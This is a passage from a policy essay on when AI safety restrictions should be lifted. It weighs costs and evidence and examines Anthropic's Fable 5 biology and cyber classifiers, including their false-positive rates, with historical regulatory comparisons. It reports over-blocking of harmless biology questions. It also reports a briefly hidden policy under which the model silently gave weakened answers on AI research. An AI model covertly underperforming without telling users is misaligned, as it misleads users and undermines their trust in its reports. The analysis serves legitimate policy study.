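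If L is infinite, any rule with finite harms is worth keeping as long as p and e are above zero. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people regard extinction as almost immeasurably bad because it would prevent all future lives, and that calculations with infinities tend to produce absurd conclusions. For example, a block on biology answers might have a tiny chance of preventing extinction and an equal chance of causing it by slowing work on a vaccine. The infinite loss then appears on both sides, and the calculation gives no answer.

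Catastrophic losses still belong in the calculation. But someone who defends a rule by citing an enormous potential loss should say what evidence would change their mind. If no evidence would, they are proposing a permanent rule and should defend it as one.

### Who has to prove what

When people can't settle a dispute with numbers, the result often depends on who has the burden of proof. A rule of uncertain value will go if its defenders must show that it is needed, but stay if its critics must show that removing it is safe. People can also apply one standard to adopting a rule and another to removing it, and the main positions in AI policy differ in how well they avoid this.

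Precautionary arguments put the burden of proof on whoever wants less protection. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that regulators may have to act on limited information, because it could be too late by the time they understand a danger properly. They compare AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread. The comparison also applies to removing a rule, because a restriction that works only while few people have a capability will become less effective as the capability spreads, and may become useless even though the danger has grown.

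Kolt and colleagues also want regulators to adapt rules to new information. They observe that prominent AI governance frameworks allow for changes but don't specify what information would lead to them. For instance, it is unclear what the European Union would need to learn before adding an AI application to its list of high-risk systems or removing one. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, since detailed rules cannot anticipate everything. But if regulators can tighten a rule on suspicion and have no stated basis for loosening it, they will probably tighten rules more often than they loosen them.

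*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. Developers choose what to disclose, some harms are difficult to measure, and a good record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during its tenth launch. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also used calls for more research to delay regulation.

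For Casper and colleagues, the answer depends on the type of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their AI systems, while process rules limit how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which usually cost less and help people find out whether the risk is real.

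The distinction between substantive rules and reporting duties suggests a test for removal, although its proponents do not set one out. A block on biology answers is a substantive rule, so if the evidence for it is refuted, the lack of understanding becomes an argument for lifting it. A duty to report incidents should remain in that case, because officials would need the reports to find out whether the danger exists. But if the duty is justified by ignorance, that justification ends once researchers have answered the question, or if the reports turn out to be uninformative.

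Casper and colleagues were responding partly to *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, which argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". The two sides still agree on some important points. Supporters of evidence-based policy also warn that people can use demands for evidence to justify inaction. Many of them want governments to require more disclosure, monitor AI's effects after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats, all of which would produce evidence.

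Applied consistently, the standard in that article would require stronger evidence for removals that commit the developer to more. Loosening a classifier for three months commits a developer to very little, so modest evidence should be enough. Releasing weights is permanent and should require strong evidence. Someone who demands strong evidence for every restriction but accepts an underpowered null result as grounds for releasing weights has switched standards. So has someone who adopts a restriction on suspicion but won't remove it until that suspicion is completely refuted, even though they could easily restore it.

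Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions need to be justified, and that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Instead of restricting access to AI, they would mostly invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They also prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions prove false. Screening DNA orders is one such policy, because it protects against biological attacks whether or not the attackers use AI. Policies like this would rarely need to be removed when a threat model is refuted.

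*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, gives three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it acts on anticipated harm, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal government process. The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. A precautionary restriction that loses its supporting evidence would have trouble meeting that standard, so the principle that counts against adopting it also supports removing it.

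Their historical example is encryption, software that makes messages unreadable to outsiders. The US government restricted its export and proposed to require a way for officials to read private messages, arguing that encryption would help criminals avoid the police. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. Criminals can use encryption like anyone else, so the threat model still held, but removing the restrictions was a good decision anyway. In terms of the formula, p was high, but C was very large.

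Resilience is less helpful in deciding when to remove a rule. Better screening takes time and money, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has done little to build resilience. They also accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, although they expect open-weight models to catch up within months. If a government lifts a restriction because screening will eventually replace it, people will be less protected until the screening works.

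Open-weight models are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, who cautiously support open releases but concede that these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise policymakers to be ready to change course, but policymakers can only do that for future models, because released weights can't be recalled. Even someone who would normally put the burden of proof on a restriction's defenders therefore has reason to ask for more evidence from whoever wants to lift this one.

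### Rules whose purpose nobody knows

Sometimes a reviewer cannot find out what a rule was for. The usual advice, known as Chesterton's fence, comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton. He described a reformer who wants to remove a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. Chesterton argued that the reformer should first find out why someone built it, and only then decide whether to remove it.

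Before removing an AI safeguard, it is sensible to ask what it was for, since it may look useless only because another layer is working. An engineer who removes a classifier without asking may discover its purpose only when the other layer fails.

The advice requires a reviewer to understand the rule's purpose, not to prove that nothing bad could happen without it. Defenders of a rule can abuse this advice by suggesting a new possible purpose each time the reviewer eliminates one, or by insisting on a search that nobody is assigned to do. The rule then becomes permanent because its authors didn't write down their reasons, which rewards bad record-keeping.

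AI companies have less excuse than Chesterton's reformer for not knowing why a rule exists. Their safety frameworks are only a few years old, so many of the people who wrote the rules are still available to ask. A reviewer could spend a month questioning them, reading old test results and checking whether other safeguards depend on the rule. If he finds a purpose, he can estimate p, L, e and C for it. If he finds none and the rule is easy to restore, he can lift it for a small group of users and monitor the results. If lifting it would be irreversible, he has reason to search for longer, but he should still set a date for the decision.

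## What does it cost to keep a restriction that is no longer justified?

In the formula p × L × e > C, the cost C combines losses that fall on different people into one number. The table lists six of these losses and summarizes the evidence on each for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

| Cost | Who bears it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked legitimate work | Users with harmless questions | Measured by Anthropic and by outside testers |
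| Delay | Users waiting for access, and people who would benefit from their work | Some dates are public, but the value of the lost time is unknown |
| Money and computing | The developer and its customers | Scattered reports |
| Weaker defence | Security teams that lose a tool, and the people they protect | Argued, not measured |
| Safety staff kept on the wrong problem | People exposed to a more serious danger | One disclosed transfer of staff |
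| Lost trust in later warnings | People the next warning is meant to protect | Argued by critics |

### A block that was wider than its reason

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the public version of Mythos 5, which the company offers to selected partners with fewer safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about biology or chemistry, they usually sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The company calls this a fallback.

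Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it went further because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed AI models built specifically for proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy.

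The block covered far more than dangerous research because Anthropic had added a large safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains this margin using cybersecurity, and the biology classifier works the same way. If requests are ordered from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, a developer could have the classifier start blocking where they become ambiguous. Anthropic starts closer to the harmless end, so the classifier also blocks requests that are probably fine. If an attacker makes a harmful request look somewhat safer than it is, the classifier will probably still catch it. The margin also causes more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

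Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while staff built a more precise classifier. Biology users therefore went without answers to almost all their biology questions so that programmers and others could have the model sooner.

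Nobody had refuted the threat model. Anthropic still says that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company treats the underlying model as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It judges that the model cannot yet replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones, but says this judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models. These are the company's own assessments, and they support restricting some biology questions, but not a question about why natural selection might favour tall giraffes, which Fable 5's classifier blocked.

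### How much harmless work the classifier blocked

At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure covers all users, including the many who never ask about biology, so it is a poor guide to what a biology student would have experienced.

The giraffe question comes from *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test from June 2026. The tester gave 120 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, to both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus answered all of them, but Fable's classifier blocked 43 (36 percent), concentrated in a few subjects.

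| Subject | Questions blocked by Fable 5's classifier |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The overall rate of 36 percent depends on the mix of subjects, so the rates for each subject are more useful. The classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions. That is a small sample, but if the true rate were 80 percent, the classifier would block all 15 only about 4 percent of the time, so the true rate was probably higher. The test is weaker evidence that the classifier was more likely to block high-school biology questions than virology questions, since a gap of four questions could easily be chance.

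*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that professional testers found a similar pattern. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. It refused about 35 percent of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. The cybersecurity result differs from that of the anonymous test, perhaps because practical tasks triggered the classifier and exam questions about concepts did not.

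How much a block harms the user depends on whether another model answers instead. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, and 56 percent when every refusal counted as a failure. For exam questions, then, a block does very little harm if there is a fallback, but a great deal if there isn't. Users of Anthropic's own apps got the fallback automatically. Developers who connected their software to Fable directly got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

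When a research request falls back from Mythos 5 to Opus, the user loses the difference in ability between the two models. Anthropic reports that in blind comparisons, its scientists preferred hypotheses from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80 percent of the time. This is the right comparison, though the hypotheses they preferred weren't necessarily correct. A second result exaggerates the loss because it compares Mythos 5 with having no AI tools, whereas a user whose request falls back still has Opus. In that exercise, pairs of biologists and AI specialists used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease in 16 hours. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools.

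Anthropic also considered the crop exercise the strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might help people develop new weapons, because two of the three teams without specialist knowledge outperformed all three specialist teams. The same ability made the model more useful to a plant scientist and more dangerous if misused. As models improve, a restriction can block more benefits and also prevent more harm.

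Ordinary tests of over-refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmless requests, can entirely miss the harm done by an unjustified restriction, because a separate classifier can block a request before it reaches the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but the company ran that test on the Mythos version, which has more permissive safeguards.

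### The August revision

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what it should block, describing harmless uses in more detail and consulting experts inside and outside the company. They then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own testing.

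Users should now see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and doctors should get more help with clinical tasks. Fable 5 still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model, now Opus 5. The company acknowledges that this leaves Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

The 85 percent figure is a relative reduction that Anthropic measured itself, and the announcement doesn't give the number of fallbacks before or after. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic published a few weeks later, applies the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower claim than a reduction in all biology fallbacks. A virologist may therefore have noticed no change. Outsiders could check part of the claim by putting the same 120 exam questions to the new classifier.

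A more important gap is that Anthropic published no missed-harm rate (the share of harmful requests that the classifier lets through) with the announcement. A developer can always reduce false positives by blocking less, so the reduction is an improvement only if the classifier still catches dangerous requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research that could be used for good or harm.

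"Met by another safeguard" fits best of the five grounds for revision. The new classifier was supposed to stop the same dangerous requests, so Anthropic no longer needed to block most of the harmless ones. Complaints may have hastened the change, but Anthropic had said on launch day that it hoped to narrow the block as soon as possible.

The broad block was arguably justified while Anthropic had no better classifier, but it would have become unjustified if the company had kept it after August. Fable 5 was offline for part of June under a government order, so the block affected users for only about 40 days. The remaining limits on professional research are a separate case because Anthropic still has a reason for them. They obstruct drug research, but counting that as harm from an unjustified rule would assume that the threat model is false.

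### Delay, money and staff time

Professional biologists have had to wait longer than students. In June, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would be able to use Mythos 5 for biology in the coming weeks. When it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it said it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme developed with the US government, and that wider enrolment would open soon. Life scientists could apply by the time Anthropic released a later model, described in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. These dates show roughly how long people waited, but estimating the cost would require knowing which projects stalled and how much faster they would have gone with Mythos instead of Opus.

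The financial cost is also uncertain. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions. This suggests some lost business, but it is one person's account of his own customers. False positives can also waste work on harmless tasks. In the anonymous test, each block produced an error message, and the tester warned that one error could halt a job shared among several AI agents.

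Classifiers also use computing power, because they have to check harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. Anthropic doesn't give the amount in its announcements about Fable 5. Narrowing what a classifier blocks would save little computing power, since it would still have to check the requests it allows. A developer could save more only by switching the classifier off or replacing it with one that uses less.

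Safety staff are perhaps the scarcest resource. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved people from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's safeguards. Those people presumably stopped doing other work. Their time would have been wasted if the threat had been imaginary, but the company had good reason to think it was real. A developer could record which projects it postpones to maintain each safeguard, then check whether those projects addressed more likely dangers.

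### Defenders who lose a tool

In cybersecurity, a restriction can make people less safe by taking a tool away from defenders. Defenders need to find flaws in their software before attackers do, and the request "find the security flaws in this code" looks the same from either. At launch, Fable's classifiers blocked such requests. Selected defenders of critical software could use Mythos 5 instead, so the block mainly affected people outside that group.

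The classifier Anthropic added after the government's June order made the problem worse for a while by flagging harmless coding and debugging more often. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026) reports that dozens of security experts signed a letter urging the government to lift the order. The letter is evidence of professional opinion, but to measure the harm, researchers would have to compare how quickly similar security teams, with and without access, found and fixed flaws in their software.

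Anthropic relaxed the restriction in September with Fable 5.1. It says that the new cybersecurity safeguards block 60 percent fewer harmless requests by mistake, and that users of its coding tool can expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. The model still may not write code that exploits them, and it sends several other tasks to Opus, including penetration testing, in which a security team attacks its own systems to find weaknesses.

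The 60 percent figure therefore combines two changes that a reviewer would want to see separately. Interventions fall when the classifier stops mistaking ordinary debugging for an attack. They also fall when the developer decides that searching for flaws is acceptable, but that decision doesn't make the classifier more accurate and needs its own justification. Anthropic widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks. Users should still see fewer false positives than with Fable 5 at launch, but more interventions than with Opus 5.

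Biology was different. Fable 5.1 kept the revised biology safeguards, and questions about research and development in the life sciences still go to Opus.

### Limits that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on helping people build advanced AI models. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, although it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Users received a notice when another model answered their biology questions, but Fable 5 would answer AI research questions itself, less well than it could, without telling the user.

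The restriction appeared in a passage of the 319-page system card, quoted in part by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. It covered work such as designing specialized AI chips and the systems used to train large models. Anthropic planned to weaken the model's answers to these requests by methods such as altering the user's prompt or the model's internal activity. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

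Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. The company soon apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but made it visible, with a fallback to Opus 4.8, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

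A hidden limit does harm beyond the small share of traffic it affects. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 for help with a training method and gets a poor answer. The method may be bad, the model may not understand it, or Anthropic may have weakened the answer. Because the researcher can't tell which, they have reason to doubt every disappointing answer, including those Anthropic didn't weaken. With a visible block, they would lose one answer and know to look for help elsewhere.

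Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying that the policy lent weight to the claim that AI safety is hype that labs use to justify monopolistic behaviour. If he is right, people may pay less attention the next time Anthropic warns of a real danger. That is plausible, especially since the restriction also hindered Anthropic's competitors, but it is still a prediction. Surveys of researchers before and after such an episode could test it, preferably by asking whether they believe specific warnings, not just whether they like the company.

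### What complaints leave out

Defenders of a strict safeguard have a good reply to much of this evidence. Users know when a classifier has blocked a harmless question and can complain about it, but nobody reports the attack that a classifier prevented. If a developer decides how strict to be by counting complaints, it will see the harm the safeguard does and little of the benefit, and will loosen it too much.

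Suppose, using invented figures, that Fable 5 receives 100,000 biology requests a week, of which 20 are harmful. The launch classifier blocks all 20, along with 90,000 harmless requests. The revised classifier blocks 85 percent fewer harmless requests, leaving 13,500 blocked. If each unnecessary fallback costs the user $1, the revision saves users $76,500 a week.

The revision is worthwhile if the harmful requests the classifier misses each week have a total expected harm below $76,500. That limit works out to $15,300 per request if it misses five a week. If a missed request has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack that does $1 trillion of damage, its expected harm is $1 million, and the revision is a mistake even if the classifier misses only one a week. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected harm is $1,000, and the revision is worthwhile whether the classifier misses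 one or five. Complaints would fall by the same amount in all of these cases.

But complaint counts may also understate the damage from a restriction, particularly when it affects people who have no public platform or who don't know it exists. A student who gets an adequate answer from Opus may not bother to complain, and a biologist who has heard that Fable is useless for research may never try it. Under the hidden limits, users could not have known there was anything to complain about.

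Better data would correct for both problems. A developer could run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, including some disguised as ordinary research, and publish the share each one missed. Biologists could review a random sample of blocked requests, without knowing what the classifier had decided, to estimate how many were harmless. Comparing Fable's and Opus's answers to those harmless requests would show how much users lost through the fallback.

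Random samples are less useful for finding missed harms because harmful requests are rare. In the example, the revised classifier allows about 86,500 requests a week. Even if five of them are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 6 percent chance of including any. The developer would need to look more closely at suspicious accounts and rely on the fixed set of harmful requests.

Anthropic has had much of the data needed for such a study. When it launched Fable 5, it required that it keep all traffic for 30 days, partly to help identify false positives. Because of this requirement, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, since Anthropic would have stored its private questions. In September, Anthropic began letting eligible business customers use Fable without this storage, and it plans to have them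 keep the data on their own systems and conduct any human review themselves by default. This gives customers more privacy but will leave Anthropic with a less complete sample for judging whether its safeguards are too strict or too loose.

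## Why do safety rules outlive their reasons, and what do other fields show?

Even good data about a safeguard doesn't guarantee that anyone will change it. DeLong's *Repealing Rules* described almost fifty years of US regulation as a one-way ratchet, because officials nearly always debated whether to add controls, not whether to remove them. Bardach and Kagan's *Going by the Book* has a chapter on what they called the regulatory ratchet, and other researchers have since explained parts of it in more detail.

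### Blame for visible harm

An official who removes a safety rule risks being blamed if an accident follows, but if the official keeps a useless rule, the people who lose out may never know. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains.

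Drug approval is a well-studied example. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worries too much about approving drugs that kill people and too little about withholding drugs that would have saved them. In their model, a drug has a chance i of saving a patient and a chance r of killing the patient. Someone who counts all deaths equally should accept the drug whenever i is greater than r. Someone who counts deaths caused by the drug w times as heavily as other deaths accepts it only if i is greater than w × r. If w is 1.5, a drug with a 10 percent chance of killing the patient must have more than a 15 percent chance of saving them.

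The same bias would distort the earlier biology block example, in which the full rule was best when the estimate was above 9 percent, the narrower rule between 3 and 9 percent, and no rule below 3 percent. If an official gives three times as much weight to harm he could be blamed for, his cut-offs fall to 3 and 1 percent. When one strong null result lowers the estimate to 8 percent, he keeps the full rule, although the narrower one would be better. When a second lowers it to 2 percent, he keeps the narrower rule, although having no rule would be better.

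*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page by critics of the agency, points out that approving a harmful drug is a self-correcting mistake because its victims can be identified, while the people harmed by withholding a good drug cannot. Similarly, an incident may reveal that a developer was wrong to remove a classifier, but no incident will reveal that it was wrong to keep one. This is a good argument for examining restrictions more closely, though if the first incident is a catastrophe, the correction will come too late to prevent the harm.

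Officials can overcome this kind of caution. A 1992 law set target times for FDA decisions and let the agency charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewing. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 months in 2003, and that on average the United States no longer clearly lags behind other countries.

### Investments in the old rule

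Political scientists use the term path dependence for processes in which early choices become harder to reverse over time. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) illustrates it with an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The final mix could be almost anything, but the first few draws largely determine it.

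Rules can persist because people adapt to them. Pierson emphasizes set-up costs, learning, the benefits of doing what others do, and expectations about what others will do next. A developer that blocks dangerous biology questions might hire reviewers and write software that relies on the block, while its customers learn to work with the fallback model. Each investment makes keeping the block more attractive than switching to an alternative that nobody has built.

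Some of this inertia is reasonable. Pierson notes that earlier investments may keep producing benefits, and that people would have to invest again to get those benefits from a new system. A reviewer should count the future benefits but not the original investment.

People who have adapted to a rule also have reasons to defend it. Lee (2019), in *The Regulatory Ratchet*, expects the people who benefit from a regulation to oppose its repeal, along with the lawyers and others who help them claim the benefits and the businesses that supply those benefits. Grocers, for example, lobby against cuts to food stamps. The people who pay for a regulation are often numerous and unorganized, and each loses too little to justify campaigning against it. An AI company that has paid for an expensive safeguard might likewise want to keep the requirement so that new rivals have to pay too.

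One of Lee's examples shows how an arrangement can outlive the rule that produced it, though he is a firm critic of regulation and gives little attention to rules that work. During the Second World War, the US government capped wages, so employers competed for workers by offering health insurance instead. The government excluded most of this insurance from taxable income. The wage caps ended, but the tax advantage survived, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 1954. In Lee's illustration, a worker who earns $50,000 and pays tax at 20 percent saves $600 a year if his employer buys his $3,000 policy.

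An AI safeguard could spread in the same way. A hospital might require it in a contract, an insurer might make it a condition of cover, and a legislature might copy the developer's threshold into a law. If researchers later refute the threat model, the developer can change its own policy, but it still has to persuade the hospital, the insurer and the legislature to change their requirements.

Changing a government rule is also slow and legally risky. Blais and Wagner (2008), in *Emerging Science, Adaptive Regulation, and the Problem of Rulemaking Ruts*, say that US agencies are increasingly reluctant to revisit rules even when the facts behind them have changed. They attribute this mainly to courts, which require agencies to justify their decisions in great detail. According to one count they cite, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) won only 53 percent of the challenges to its rules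 in the 1990s. They also cite sceptics who found that agencies still make plenty of rules.

Blais and Wagner are mostly concerned about pollution standards that have become too weak. Their concern usefully corrects the idea of a ratchet, because inertia preserves whatever rule exists, including one that no longer protects people. They add that when an agency does revise a standard, the change may be as likely to favour the regulated companies as the public. The Incidental Economist, a blog, also objects that special interests often weaken regulations over time, and suggests finance as an example.

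The ratchet describes rules that companies set for themselves even less well, since AI developers have mostly loosened their safety frameworks when revising them. Unlike government agencies, AI companies can lose customers to rivals, and this competition can lead them to drop a safeguard quickly, whether it is obsolete or still necessary.

### Beliefs that survive their correction

People may keep relying on a claim after they learn that it is false. In an experiment that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, participants read messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It was weaker when the correction came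 with another explanation, such as evidence of arson.

Institutions may have the same problem. Pierson cites research suggesting that people in complicated political settings accept information that fits their existing view of the world and filter out what doesn't. That view is even harder to change when colleagues share it.

A developer that withdraws a threat model should therefore explain what its staff ought to believe instead. For example, someone who has repeated the claim that AI drives 80 percent of ransomware attacks will find it easier to drop if he knows how most break-ins happen. This persistence can also harm safety, because people may keep repeating that a danger has been disproved long after the evidence against it has been discredited.

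### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory, settle in people's intestines and give them cancer. In 1974 Paul Berg and other prominent researchers asked their colleagues to postpone the most worrying experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment.

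The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the research, issued guidelines based on this idea in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which was close to ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which required a sealed facility. They also required weakened bacteria for some experiments and prohibited a few others. The rules were precautionary, since nobody had shown that the experiments were dangerous.

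Researchers then examined the threat model step by step. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, infectious disease specialists reviewed the evidence on K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and concluded that it survives poorly in the human gut and that added DNA was very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic germ. Biologists also discovered that year that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove. These interruptions make it harder for a bacterium to produce an animal protein by accident.

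A team at NIH led by Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe tested something close to the worst case. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. In results published in 1979, bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the animals. Critics pointed out that some other forms of the copied DNA could still cause infection, though much less readily than the virus itself. They also doubted that one virus in one bacterial strain could represent every experiment.

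NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages. In December 1978 it exempted many experiments and lowered the containment level for others. In 1980 it moved most work with K-12 to the lowest level. In 1982 it simplified the rules again, after rejecting a proposal to make them voluntary. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments since Asilomar had endangered public health. That record is reassuring, although the remaining precautions may partly explain it.

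Several features of the guidelines made them easier to revise. NIH had issued them itself, and Congress passed none of the bills it considered in 1977 to regulate the research, so NIH could change them without a new statute. NIH also had a standing advisory committee to review new evidence. Because the guidelines had graded levels, the committee could recommend moving one kind of experiment from P3 to P2 without declaring the whole field safe. The burden fell on scientists who understood the rules and had good reason to ask for changes, unlike the scattered and uninformed public in Lee's account.

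That last feature was also a weakness, because biologists were helping to judge whether restrictions on biologists were necessary, and NIH was both promoting the research and setting its rules. In 1978 the government responded by requiring the advisory committee to include more members from outside the field. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest, with more money at stake.

### Saccharin

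In March 1977, the FDA announced that it would ban the artificial sweetener saccharin in food, after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in male rats whose diet was up to 5 percent saccharin. The agency had little choice under the Delaney Clause, a 1958 law that prohibits food additives found to cause cancer in people or animals. The clause doesn't allow the agency to weigh the dose or the additive's benefits.

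The United States had already banned cyclamate, another sweetener, so banning saccharin would have left dieters and people with diabetes almost no alternative to sugar. After many of them protested, Congress blocked the ban in November 1977 and instead required a warning on products containing saccharin. It renewed the block repeatedly while research continued.

The research undermined the threat model in two ways. In a 1980 study, Robert Hoover and Patricia Strasser of the National Cancer Institute compared about 3,000 people with bladder cancer to 5,800 without it, and found no overall increase in risk among users of artificial sweeteners. Later studies found that, in rats given very high doses, sodium saccharin combined with other substances in their unusually concentrated urine to form tiny crystals. These damaged the bladder lining, and the repeated regrowth of cells eventually led to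 tumours. Human urine has a different composition and does not form the crystals in this way.

The rats really had developed cancer, so nobody had to discredit the original study. The error was assuming that the same process would occur in people. Identifying that error is much stronger evidence than a null result, because it explains why the danger appeared in the experiment and why it should not appear elsewhere.

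The FDA withdrew its proposed ban on saccharin in 1991, but the warning label stayed until December 2000. One reason was that a statute required the label, so the FDA could not remove it. Another was that a separate government programme still listed saccharin as a likely human carcinogen. In 1997 an advisory panel to that programme voted 4 to 3 to keep it on the list. The following year, the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded that the mechanism that caused tumours in rats did not apply to people. The programme removed saccharin from its list in May 2000, and Congress repealed the label requirement seven months later.

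There was also little urgency to remove the label, because it did not stop anyone from buying saccharin and by the 1980s consumers had other sweeteners to choose from. Members of Congress would have gained little credit for removing a cancer warning and taken some risk of blame. The rule lasted for 23 years partly because it imposed relatively little burden. A ban would have done more damage and probably provoked more opposition.

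The EPA kept saccharin on its lists of hazardous waste until December 2010, ten years after the label was repealed. The listing relied on the same cancer findings as the label, but someone still had to ask the agency to change its rule, and the agency then had to propose the change and go through the procedure.

### Peanuts

In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergies not to feed them peanuts until age three, on the theory that an infant's immature immune system might become sensitized to the food. The advice seemed cautious but had very little direct evidence behind it.

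In January 2008 the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew its advice to delay feeding peanuts to children at high risk of allergies, saying it had found no convincing evidence that the delay prevented them. In AI policy terms, the threat model was unsupported but not yet refuted. The academy did not tell parents to start feeding peanuts early, so those who had learned to fear peanuts had no strong reason to change what they did.

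Later in 2008, George Du Toit, Gideon Lack and colleagues reported that peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish schoolchildren in Britain as in Israel, where infants commonly eat a peanut snack. This suggested that early eating might protect children, but other differences between the countries could have explained the gap. They were already running a randomized trial, Learning Early about Peanut Allergy (LEAP), to test whether early eating was protective.

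The LEAP trial, published in 2015, enrolled 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months with severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. The researchers randomly assigned them to either regularly eat or avoid peanut products until the age of five.

| Infants' skin test for peanut at the start | Allergic at age five after avoiding peanuts | Allergic at age five after eating peanuts |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 13.7 percent | 1.9 percent |
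| Mild reaction | 35.3 percent | 10.6 percent |

Among infants with no initial reaction, avoidance therefore led to about 12 extra cases of allergy per 100 children. In the formula p × L × e > C, e was negative for these infants because avoidance increased the harm it was supposed to prevent. One proposed explanation is that infants with eczema can become sensitized to a food through damaged skin, while eating it helps the immune system tolerate it.

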